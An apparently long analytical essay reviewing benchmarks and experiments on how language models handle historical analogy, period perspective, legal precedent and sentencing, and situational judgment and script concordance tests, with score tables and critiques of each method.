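Language models did poorly on early tests of analogy. In *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT chose the matching story in about 30% of multiple-choice questions, compared with over 85% for people.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, were the first to test historical analogies specifically. They gave models a description of an event and asked for a similar one from history. Twenty of the events had a widely accepted answer, such as the flu pandemic of 1918 for COVID-19, and 160 did not. To score the rest, GPT-4 summarised each event under four headings (topic, background, process and result) and rated the similarity under each heading from 1 to 4. The score adds up, over the four headings,

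weight × similarity rating × (0.35 − word overlap)

where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. Subtracting the overlap in wording prevents a model from earning a high score with a near-copy of the original event. Process and result have a weight of 2, background 1 and topic 0.5, so a shared course of events counts for more than a shared subject. This is close to the spirit of structure mapping.

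On events without an accepted answer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 3.69 out of 7.7 when asked directly, and 3.93 with a procedure that proposed several candidates, checked on Wikipedia that they were real, and replaced unsuitable ones. The scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with rankings by people, but Li and colleagues chose the weights in the score to maximise that agreement on the same events, so the figure is probably too high.

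A more serious problem is that the score depends on how both events ended. A health official in March 1976 could not have compared the outcome of the Fort Dix outbreak with that of the 1918 pandemic, because the outbreak had no outcome yet. Li and colleagues illustrate a good analogy with a comparison to 1918, the same comparison that misled officials in 1976. The 1918 pandemic suited COVID-19 much better because the new virus was already spreading around the world. The quality of an analogy therefore depends on facts about the present as much as on knowledge of the past.

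Some practical systems also look for similarities without looking for differences. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a chatbot for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that answers questions about modern subjects, such as social media, by choosing one of 108 stories. The selection step explains why the story is relevant but not where the comparison fails. A government ministry using such a system would need that second explanation much more than a museum does.

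Sen and colleagues tested the choice itself, although with business problems rather than historical ones. They gave 199 business students and eight models two short stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour with several weak beams that converge on it. The other, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be noticed. They then gave each participant one of two problems to solve, for which one story was useful and the other was a decoy. A factory's supply problem called for splitting and converging, and a personnel problem called for recognising survivorship bias.

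Sen and colleagues measured recall, the share of cases with a useful story in which people or models used it, and precision, the share of the stories they used that were useful. Without a hint, students facing the personnel problem used the dolphin story 13 times and missed it 46 times, for a recall of 22%. No students facing the factory problem used it, so its precision was 100%.

After a hint that one of the stories could help, the models' recall rose to nearly 100%, while the students' stayed between 20% and 40%. But the students were usually more precise, at 70% to 75%. The models that reason step by step came close, and xAI's Grok 3 mini did better. The weaker models often matched surface details, such as the doctor's targeted beams with "targeted training programs". Reasoning models made more sophisticated mistakes. Some argued that the company should give each department its own training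 because the doctor had split the beam, which is coherent but misses the survivorship bias.

The near-perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because the models had the stories in front of them and, as Sen and colleagues suspect, may have treated a hint as an instruction to use one. The models were also old or small, so the lower precision may not apply to current ones. Including a plausible decoy is still a good way to test how well a model chooses an analogy separately from its ability to find one.

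### Seeing the past as people saw it

Using an analogy well also requires knowing what people in the past could have known. Anyone who compares a new outbreak with March 1976 has to set aside the fact that no pandemic followed. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the related ability to answer as someone from a particular time and place would have.

Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of its source, such as a hobbyist's radio textbook from 1924. Some questions require the model to supply facts or a missing passage, and others require it to write a new passage that could have appeared in the source. A few are trick questions, which the model should decline to answer. One example is a question about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, to be answered from the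 viewpoint of that textbook, when nobody had invented one yet.

The answer key is what people of the period actually wrote. For 520 of the simpler questions, a model grader compares the new answer with the authentic one, without labels, and the new answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 have many acceptable answers, so the benchmark gives partial credit:

1. For each question, the researchers collect authentic answers and several imperfect ones, some from other historical texts and some written by AI.
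2. The grader compares every pair and chooses the one that better fits the context. A rubric lists reasons to reject particular answers.
3. A statistical method similar to chess ratings turns the wins and losses into a strength, θ, for each answer. The chance that answer A beats answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB)), so a lead of 1 point means winning about 73% of the time.
4. The grader compares the new answer with all the others, and its strength becomes a score from 0 to 1. The scale gives the average authentic answer 0.90.

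One question was how an American army engineer in 1861 would have judged smooth-bore coastal guns and the newer rifled type. GPT-4o's answer, that both would remain useful "until rifled technology matures further", scored 0.16. Underwood and colleagues suspect that this phrase lowered the score, because the rubric penalised answers that were too sure rifled guns would eventually prevail.

The main results, out of 100, were:

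| Model | Missing passages | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Talkie 1930 (tuned to follow instructions) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |

The best models know the period very well but write about it less convincingly. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since even authentic passages average about 90 on new writing. The rest comes largely from caricature, such as too many "thees" and "thous" or exaggeratedly pious women. Differences of less than 11 points in this column may be due to chance, so the top five models are effectively tied. Anthropic's models are missing because the graders were Claude models.

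Talkie 1930 is trained only on texts from before 1931, so it has almost no hindsight, but it did badly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), by three of the same researchers, had tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require training on period texts. Talkie did do best when the researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the authentic answers. But when the models had to write their own answers, those with full knowledge of later history did much better. Setting hindsight aside seems to be a skill that a capable model can partly learn, as a good historian does.

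People are unreliable judges of such writing, which is one reason to compare answers head to head. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed two humanities scholars a mixture of real Victorian excerpts and machine-written ones, and each scholar mistook about 40% of the real ones for machine text. In Chronologic's check, human readers agreed with the ranking 69% of the time and with each other 67% of the time. The grader is therefore about as reliable as a single human reader on these questions, many of which the researchers chose because they were close.

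Chronologic does not ask a model to apply the past to a new problem. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, which used real dilemmas from scientific research. They compared four models' answers with expert opinions under five headings and concluded that the models struggled with historically grounded reasoning. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.38 on the historical and theoretical section, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for identifying the key factors, but their proposed solutions scored lower still, at 0.25 to 0.30.

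The scores also measure how closely an answer matches the expert's in wording and meaning, so a model that cited a better precedent than the expert did would lose marks. The experts wrote short opinions, which language models then rearranged under the five headings, so the answer key for history was partly machine-made. The study is weak evidence about the models of 2024 and almost no evidence about current ones.

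### A test item for choosing and limiting an analogy

Asking a model what happened at Fort Dix, or why officials thought of 1918, tests recall. To test how a model chooses an analogy, a question needs a right answer that depends on the details of the present case. A disguised version of the 1976 decision could be used for this.

The model reads a file about an invented country, where an animal virus has infected recruits at one army camp and killed one of them. The file also summarises three past outbreaks: a deadly one caused by a related virus, and two milder ones in which the vaccine came too late. The model has to say which outbreak is the best guide, name the difference that most limits the comparison, and choose between waiting, stockpiling a vaccine and vaccinating everyone. It also has to name a finding that would change its choice. Separate runs use three versions of the file:

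| Version | Change to the file | Expected change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None (baseline) |
| Causal change | The virus is killing young people in four towns with no link to the camp | More weight on the deadly outbreak, and a move towards vaccination |
| Surface change | The recruits are students at a boarding school | None |

Epidemiologists and historians would agree on the answer key in advance. They would only have to decide how the answer should change when the facts do, which is easier than agreeing on which policy was right in the original version. A model would get one point for changing its answer in the expected direction after the causal change, one for keeping its answer after the surface change, and one for naming a limit that the panel had listed. A model that always recommended vaccination would get at most two points. A test would need many such items,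 with several runs of each version, to show that the first two points reflect more than luck.

Hindsight could still affect the result. A model that identifies the case as Fort Dix may recommend stockpiling because its training data shows that no pandemic came. This would lead it to the wrong answer in the version with deaths in four towns, so comparing the versions would expose much of the problem. Testers could also ask the model afterwards to name the real event, and report its scores separately when it can. Hindsight is harder to remove from the panel, whose members know which differences mattered in 1976 and may favour them when they write the list.

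Cases that are still unfolding would avoid both problems. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests models' forecasts on a conflict that began after their training ended. Researchers could test analogies in the same way. During a crisis, they would record the historical case a model chooses, the limits it states for the comparison, and its forecasts, then score the forecasts once the outcome is known. Because each crisis has only one outcome, they would need dozens of crises to tell a good choice of analogy from a lucky one.

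## Weighing legal precedent

Judges often can't ignore an earlier case the way an official can ignore a historical comparison they distrust. In the United States and other common-law countries, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, and judges usually respect their own court's earlier rulings too. Lawyers call these earlier rulings precedents.

A judge can follow a precedent, distinguish it or, in some courts, overrule it. Suppose an appeal court once ordered a landlord to compensate a tenant who fell on an unlit staircase. A later judge could follow that ruling by ordering another landlord to pay for a similar fall, or distinguish it by finding a difference in the facts that justifies a different result, such as that the second tenant had removed the light bulb. Overruling means declaring the earlier ruling wrong, which a trial judge can't do to an appeal court's ruling. The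 US Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. In 1954 it rejected racial segregation in public schools, although it had allowed segregated trains in 1896.

As with historical analogies, only some of the differences between two cases matter. The colour of the carpet is irrelevant, but the missing bulb matters because landlords have to pay for failing to light their stairs, and this landlord had lit them.

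### Comparing cases by their factors

Computer scientists began automating part of this comparison in the 1980s. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO described each case as a set of factors, meaning typical facts that favour one side. Its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students, linked the factors to broader legal concerns. Both programs dealt with trade secrets, such as recipes and designs, which the law protects only if the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep them secret.

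In an invented case, a firm shows a possible partner the design of its new machine during negotiations. The talks fail, the other party builds a similar machine, and the firm sues. The table compares this case with two invented precedents, using five of CATO's 26 factors.

| Factor | Side it favours | New case | Case A (firm won) | Case B (partner won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm disclosed the design in negotiations | Partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
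| The partner knew the design was confidential | Firm | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm took security measures | Firm | Yes | No | No |
| The partner signed a non-disclosure agreement | Firm | No | Yes | No |
| A buyer could learn the design by taking the machine apart | Partner | Yes | No | Yes |

The firm's lawyer cites case A, in which another firm also disclosed its design to a partner who knew it was confidential, and won. The partner's lawyer distinguishes case A because the partner in that case had signed an agreement, and because nobody could have learned the design by taking the machine apart. On the first point, the firm can reply that a signed agreement matters partly because it shows that the owner tried to keep the design secret, which the firm's security measures also show. The second point is harder to answer, because nothing in case A suggested that outsiders could get the design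 by fair means.

The partner's lawyer cites case B, in which a firm lost after disclosing a design that was easy to copy. The firm's lawyer replies that in case B the partner didn't know the design was confidential and the firm had taken no security measures.

HYPO ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares with the new case every factor that the second does, and at least one more. Case A shares the disclosure and the partner's knowledge, while case B shares the disclosure and the ease of copying, so neither ranks higher. The program can set out both arguments, but a judge has to decide whether the partner's knowledge should count for more than the ease of copying.

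### Finding the differences that matter

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) turned CATO's comparison into a test for language models. In this test, a difference between two cases is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. A lawyer can downplay a difference if something else in the weaker case supports the same legal concern. In the invented example, the partner's missing signature is not significant, because the security measures also show an effort to keep the design secret, but the ease of copying is, because no other fact in case A helped the partner on the question of whether outsiders could get the design.

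The test has three tasks. Models first list all the differences that weaken a precedent, then analyse a single difference, and finally name all the significant ones. A program generated 253 pairs of cases for each task, with four factors per case, and worked out the correct answers from formal rules. The models received the rules and, for the harder tasks, a diagram linking the factors to legal concerns. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

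| Model | List the differences | Analyse one difference | Name all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning step by step | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, answering directly | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

Part of the drop in the last column comes from the scoring, which gives credit only for exactly the right set. A model that analyses each difference correctly 79% of the time will get all four right about 38% of the time, if its errors are independent. Qwen3's 34% is close to that. GPT-5's 92% would imply about 72%, but it scored 23%, so it seems to have had real trouble combining the steps.

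Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to reason longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) for its wrong answers and 3,081 for its right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer tokens when it was wrong. Difficult questions probably explain much of the pattern, because they cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning still helped Qwen3, which did far worse without it.

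This test is closer to a problem-solving benchmark than to a test of judgment. The rules specify which differences are significant, so a simple program can score 100%, and the task doesn't require judging how much a factor should count. The models tested all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### How judges, students and GPT-4o responded to a precedent

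Researchers can find out how much weight someone gives a precedent by changing the precedent and keeping the rest of the case the same. Spamann and Klöhn did this with US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The judges had 55 minutes to decide a lightly modified appeal from an international war crimes tribunal.

The real case appears to be that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief, because one version of the accused in the materials Spamann and Klöhn gave the judges has Perišić's date and place of birth. The tribunal convicted Perišić in 2011 of aiding war crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The deciding question in his appeal was whether he had to have directed his help specifically at the crimes, or whether knowingly helping an army that was committing them was enough.

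Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the precedent supported the conviction or counted against it, and whether the accused was a sympathetic or an unsympathetic man. The man's personal characteristics had no bearing on the legal question. Each judge saw one of the four combinations and decided whether to uphold the conviction.

The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but not the defendant's character.

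Only 31 or 32 judges took part (an earlier abstract by Spamann and Klöhn gives 32, later reports 31). With about 16 judges for each defendant, the 45-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. Sympathy probably mattered, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. The precedent could also have had a 20-point effect on the judges' decisions that the researchers couldn't detect.

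*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students were strongly influenced by the precedent but not by the defendant's character. They also read the case documents in a different pattern and gave different written reasons.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, the model responded strongly to the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but none of these prompts worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

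Posner and Saran's blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Anthropic's Claude drafted from the paper and they lightly edited, suggests that this tendency is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The failed prompts don't establish that, because GPT-4o might have learned the habit in training. If so, a developer could train a model to behave differently.

### Later experiments with judges and newer models

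Larger experiments with judges also found little effect of precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries a similar war crimes appeal, with a precedent that was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant. They summarised the result in the title as "No Precedent Effects". The small sample in 2016 is therefore unlikely to be the only reason precedent seemed to make no difference then.

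The effect of sympathy is less consistent. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which US state's law applied to a car accident case. Some judges had to use a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, such as the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to use a standard, which leaves more to the judge, such as the law of the state with the closest connection to the case. The study found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges, and at best weak evidence that the law did or that rules constrained them more than standards.

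Posner and Saran later gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, whether applying the rule or the standard, though some other models made errors. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion it allows.

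In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no sign that judges responded to sympathy, as we would expect if they had departed from the law to help people who deserved it. This makes it harder to treat every departure as a sign of compassion. Some look more like inconsistency or simple mistakes.

### JusticeAxis: rigid rules and unsupported discretion

GPT-4o and its successors decided narrow questions of law in these experiments. In sentencing, however, judges are supposed to consider the circumstances, so a model can fail by applying a law too mechanically or by departing from it. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure both failures.

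Tu and colleagues collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries with publicly available audio or video recordings. They replaced the participants' names and withheld the court's decision. A model receives the recordings as evidence, along with the background of the case, statutes that might apply and comparable precedents. It then has to give the charge, the type of outcome (such as prison or acquittal) and the sentence, and explain its reasons.

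Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three reference judgments for each case. One sets out what the court decided. Another is deliberately rigid and applies the statute regardless of the circumstances. The third is deliberately ungrounded and reaches a result on legal grounds that the case doesn't support. A second lawyer or professor checked each case.

Suppose that a man with no criminal record stole food from a shop and later repaid the owner. The court gave him a six-month suspended sentence. The rigid judgment ignores his clean record and the repayment, and imposes the statute's usual twelve months in prison. The ungrounded judgment acquits him because he was starving, although there is no evidence of this. If a model's answer is ten months in prison, it is closest to the rigid judgment.

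The benchmark measures closeness by comparing the type of outcome and the length of the sentence. It compares lengths on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between one and two years counts about as much as the difference between ten and twenty. The three main scores are the shares of cases in which a model's decision is closest to the court's, the rigid and the ungrounded judgment. Another score, polarity, shows which way a model tends to fail:

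polarity = (rigid failures − ungrounded failures) ÷ all failures

A polarity of +1 means that every failure was rigid, and −1 means that every failure was ungrounded. On 128 of the cases, the results were:

| Model | Closest to the court (%) | Closest to rigid (%) | Closest to ungrounded (%) | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4 | 20.3 | 45.3 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7 | 14.8 | 30.5 | −0.35 |
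| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 3.9 | +0.50 |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8 | 7.8 | 2.3 | +0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 | +0.75 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that open-weight models (the first three, which anyone can download) tend to fail by inventing grounds, while commercial models tend to fall back on the statute. This is true of their failures, but the strongest models aren't necessarily more rigid overall. GPT-5.6 was closest to the rigid judgment in seven cases, compared with 26 for Gemma 4. GPT-5.6's polarity is high because only one of its eight failures was ungrounded. With so few failures, the polarity also has a large margin of error (0.45).

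Systems rank almost the same by how often they were closest to the court as by how often they named the right charge, with a correlation of 0.98 across the seven models and seven systems built around Qwen3.8. The benchmark may therefore mostly measure general legal competence rather than a separate ability to weigh circumstances.

Some of the differences between models may reflect their ability to process audio rather than their legal judgment. Models that can't process audio received written descriptions of the recordings in the main test, which may have lowered their scores. In a system that Tu and colleagues built around Qwen3.8, replacing the recordings with such descriptions reduced average accuracy from 81% to 57%. The system assigned agents to establish each element of the crime and gave another agent lessons from earlier cases, which raised the share of decisions closest to the court's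 from 55% to 85%.

GPT-5.6 chose exactly the same sentence as the court in 85% of cases. This is surprisingly high, because judges who hear the same evidence often choose different sentences. The precedents in the file may have narrowed the options, but GPT-5.6 may also have memorised some of the cases during training. Changing the names would not stop it from recognising a widely reported crime.

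The scoring also has no category for reasonable disagreement. If another court could properly have sent the thief to prison for eight months, a model that did so would still count as rigid. Because the benchmark compares only outcomes, a model can also score well by matching the court for bad reasons.

### Does stricter mean better?

Posner and Saran ask whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge than the people in the experiment, and conclude that the answer may depend on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries". The main one is how far judges should go beyond the rules. Legal formalists think judges should decide cases by applying the law to the facts. Legal realists point out that judges' views of fairness, policy and the people before them also influence their decisions, and many think this is sometimes desirable.

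The case for the formalist view is strong in the war crimes appeal. The two defendants had done the same things, and their personal characteristics had no bearing on the legal question. A judge who upholds one conviction and overturns the other because of those characteristics treats like cases differently. The written reasons didn't mention them, so a losing defendant would have had no evidence of this to take to a higher court.

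The opposing argument is that general rules sometimes produce injustice in situations their authors didn't foresee, and that experienced judges know when to depart from them. On this view, the difference between judges and students reflects what judges learn on the job. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in the lecture. In the blog post, Posner and Saran also doubt that strict application of rules is desirable in many cases.

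But the comparison with students supports this view only if experience has made judges better at deciding such cases. Shanteau put court judges among the professions whose experts judged badly, and judges get poor feedback on their rulings. Most rulings are never appealed, an appeal may take years, and a reversal shows only that other judges disagreed. Students and judges also differ in ways other than experience. For example, students have recently taken exams that reward careful use of precedents, and judges usually have clerks to research the law for them. A Washington Post column, which the law school excerpts in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, leaves open whether the result shows judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom".

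GPT-4o's response to the precedent may have been a mistake. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, which should influence a decision less than a binding one. GPT-4o took account of which way the precedent pointed, but the experiment didn't vary the precedent's strength, so it can't show whether the model gave it the right weight. A better test would include both weak and binding precedents and check whether the binding ones changed the model's decisions more.

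Sympathy needs a similar test. A defendant's remorse or difficult childhood may be irrelevant to guilt but relevant to the sentence. A model with good judgment would ignore these facts when deciding guilt and consider them when choosing the sentence. A model that ignores them in both decisions is too rigid, and one that is influenced by them in both is too lenient. The experiment in *Judge AI* tested only a decision in which sympathy was legally irrelevant, so it can't distinguish a model that never responds to sympathy from one that ignores it only when it is irrelevant.

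Another reason AI might be too formal, according to Posner, is that models learn law largely from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide. If judges leave their real motives out of their opinions, as they did in the 2016 experiment, a model may learn to decide the way judges claim to. This could explain why GPT-4o stayed formal even when asked to predict a panel's ruling. Posner also objects that AI systems can't reliably explain their real reasons for a decision, but the 2016 experiment suggests that human judges can't or don't either.

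Posner would still prefer a person to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is an argument about who should have authority over people's lives, and it would apply even if a model had better judgment.

### Past rulings as an answer key

A benchmark that scores models against court rulings treats those rulings as correct, but courts sometimes reject their own earlier reasoning. In 2013, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Perišić on appeal because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. Less than a year later, a different panel of its appeal judges rejected that requirement in another case. A benchmark made in 2013 would have marked a model wrong for upholding the conviction, even if the model had used the interpretation that the tribunal soon adopted. A benchmark made today would still mark it wrong, because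 the acquittal stands.

Averaging the decisions of many judges removes some individual mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' sentences with the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. Every model's sentences were closer to this average than the judges' own sentences typically were. The paper suggests that the models are therefore also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

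A model can be closer to the average sentence than judges are on average, yet further from the correct one. Suppose four judges choose sentences of two, four, six and eight years. The average is five years, and the judges are on average two years away from it. A model that chooses 6.5 years is only 1.5 years away. But if the correct sentence is two years, the model is wrong by 4.5 years and the judges by an average of three. Being close to the average shows that a model is consistent with most judges, which is useful if the main problem is that similar offenders get very different sentences, but it can't reveal a bias that most of the judges share.

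Some legal questions may also have no single correct answer to put in an answer key. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise the related hope that judges can make their rulings more objective by using language models to find out what legal texts mean. If a law is open to two readings, one isn't correct just because a model always chooses it.

A lawyer advising a client needs to know what a court is likely to decide, even if the court will be wrong, so the actual ruling is still the right standard for that purpose. It is less suitable for testing whether a model should advise judges. For that, researchers could use rulings that a higher court later reversed, giving the model only the documents and precedents available to the lower court. This would show whether the model can recognise decisions that more senior judges considered wrong, though senior judges also make mistakes.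 Researchers could also ask several experienced judges to decide each case independently, to see how much they disagree.

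## Workplace and clinical tests scored against a panel of experts

Employers and medical schools have long used tests that describe a situation, ask what someone should do or conclude, and score the response against answers that many experts gave independently. These tests are useful for decisions that have no ruling or outcome to score against, such as how to respond to a colleague who takes credit for your work.

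### How a situational judgment test works

A situational judgment test describes a difficult moment at work and offers several possible responses. Test makers usually begin by asking employees and supervisors about incidents that someone handled especially well or badly, and turn these into short scenarios. They then collect possible responses, including mistakes people really make, and ask a panel of experts to rate them.

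Gatzka and Volmer's German test of teamwork, published in 2017, has 12 scenarios with four responses each. In one, you and a team member are having a heated but factual argument about how to do a shared task. You can suggest a neutral mediator, ask to continue the discussion later, try to win by refuting your colleague's arguments, or insist on your own solution. A panel of 109 team development consultants, averaging almost 16 years' experience, rated how effective each response would be. The highest-rated response counts as the best and the lowest-rated as the worst.

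The person taking the test has to pick the best and the worst response. Each correct choice earns a point, and mistaking the best response for the worst, or the reverse, loses a point. Choosing either of the two middle responses scores nothing. The total can range from −24 to +24.

Scores on such tests predict job performance modestly. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of hiring research and estimated a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for intelligence tests and 0.42 for structured interviews. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen employees would be the better performer about 58% of the time. The correlation isn't higher partly because people can recognise a good response on paper without being able to carry it out under pressure.

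### Chatbots on situational judgment tests

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave the teamwork test to five chatbots, ten times each. They compared the results with those of 276 people who had taken it while applying for pilot training. The average scores were:

| Test-taker | Score (−24 to +24) |
|---|---|
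| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's smart assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

The first three chatbots did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. Pilot applicants tend to score higher on these tests than the general population, and this group had a strong reason to try. But they were 18 to 29 years old, with an average age of 21.5, so the study can't show how chatbots compare with people who have managed a team for twenty years.

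The test is also imprecise. Mittelstädt and colleagues report that its reliability in people, meaning how consistently its questions measure the same thing, is between 0.44 and 0.67, while test makers usually want at least 0.7. In one scenario, none of the five chatbots chose the panel's best response in any of their 50 attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. A vote among the chatbots would not have corrected this error. It may not have been an error, though, because the panel consisted of Western experts, and norms about how to disagree with a colleague vary between cultures.

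Newer studies have found both higher and lower scores. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

*Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from early 2026, on a practice paper for an exam that British doctors take when applying for specialist training. Candidates choose the three most appropriate actions from a list of at least eight in some questions, and rank four or five actions from best to worst in the others. The chatbots scored between 59% and 71% overall. They averaged 80% on choosing actions but only 57% on ranking them.

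Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can recognise appropriate actions but have trouble ranking them by priority. The marking probably exaggerates this difficulty, because an action earns a mark only if it is in exactly the right position. If the correct order is ABCDE, the answer BCDEA earns nothing, even though B, C, D and E are in the right order relative to each other. The real exam gives partial credit for near misses. The study also had no human candidates for comparison and ran each question only once per chatbot.

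Ahmed and colleagues mention that GPT-4, an earlier model, reached the 92nd percentile of applicants on a similar test, an American one of professional readiness for medical students. The format may explain the high score, because candidates rate each response separately and never have to decide which of two good actions comes first.

### The script concordance test

In a situational judgment test, people make a decision based on fixed facts. Doctors also have to revise their decisions as they learn new facts, and medical schools have used the script concordance test to measure this since about 2000. A "script" here is a doctor's organised knowledge of how an illness usually presents and what to do about it.

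*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a format in which each question has three parts: a diagnosis or plan the doctor is considering, a new finding, and a scale from −2 to +2 for how the finding changes the doctor's view. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs of a 60-year-old patient who has suddenly become short of breath, then learns that the patient took a long flight last week. An answer of +2 means that the clot is now much more likely, 0 that the flight makes no difference, and −2 that the clot is much less likely.

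Experienced doctors often disagree about such questions, so the test gives partial credit. The formula is

credit = number of experts who chose the answer ÷ number who chose the most popular answer

Suppose that ten experts answer the question about the flight. Six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
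| 0 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

The total score is the average credit across questions, times 100. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 experts for an important exam, and about 60 questions spread over 20 cases, because doing well on one case doesn't reliably predict doing well on the next. They also keep many questions that divide the panel, which an ordinary exam would discard as badly written. Moderate disagreement helps to separate experienced from inexperienced doctors, although very wide disagreement only adds noise to the scores.

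The formula makes the scores easy to misread. On the question about the flight, a randomly chosen panel member would earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77 on average, and someone guessing at random would earn 0.33. A score of 77 can therefore be typical for an expert, and it doesn't necessarily mean that experts are wrong a quarter of the time. A test-taker gets 100 only by choosing the most popular answer every time, which hardly any expert does.

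People's scores generally rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) tested 155 people and found averages of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for residents (doctors training in the specialty) and 76.7 for specialists. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students’ clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) found an exception, with fifth-year students averaging 68.6 and sixth-year students 63.6. But the fifth-years were sitting a real exam, while the 23 sixth-years were volunteers with less reason to try.

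### How language models respond to new findings

Liam McCoy and colleagues tested AI models on 750 script concordance questions in a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*. The questions came from ten tests that 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors had taken. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, with 67.8. GPT-4o scored 63.9, o1-preview 58.2, DeepSeek R1 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1.

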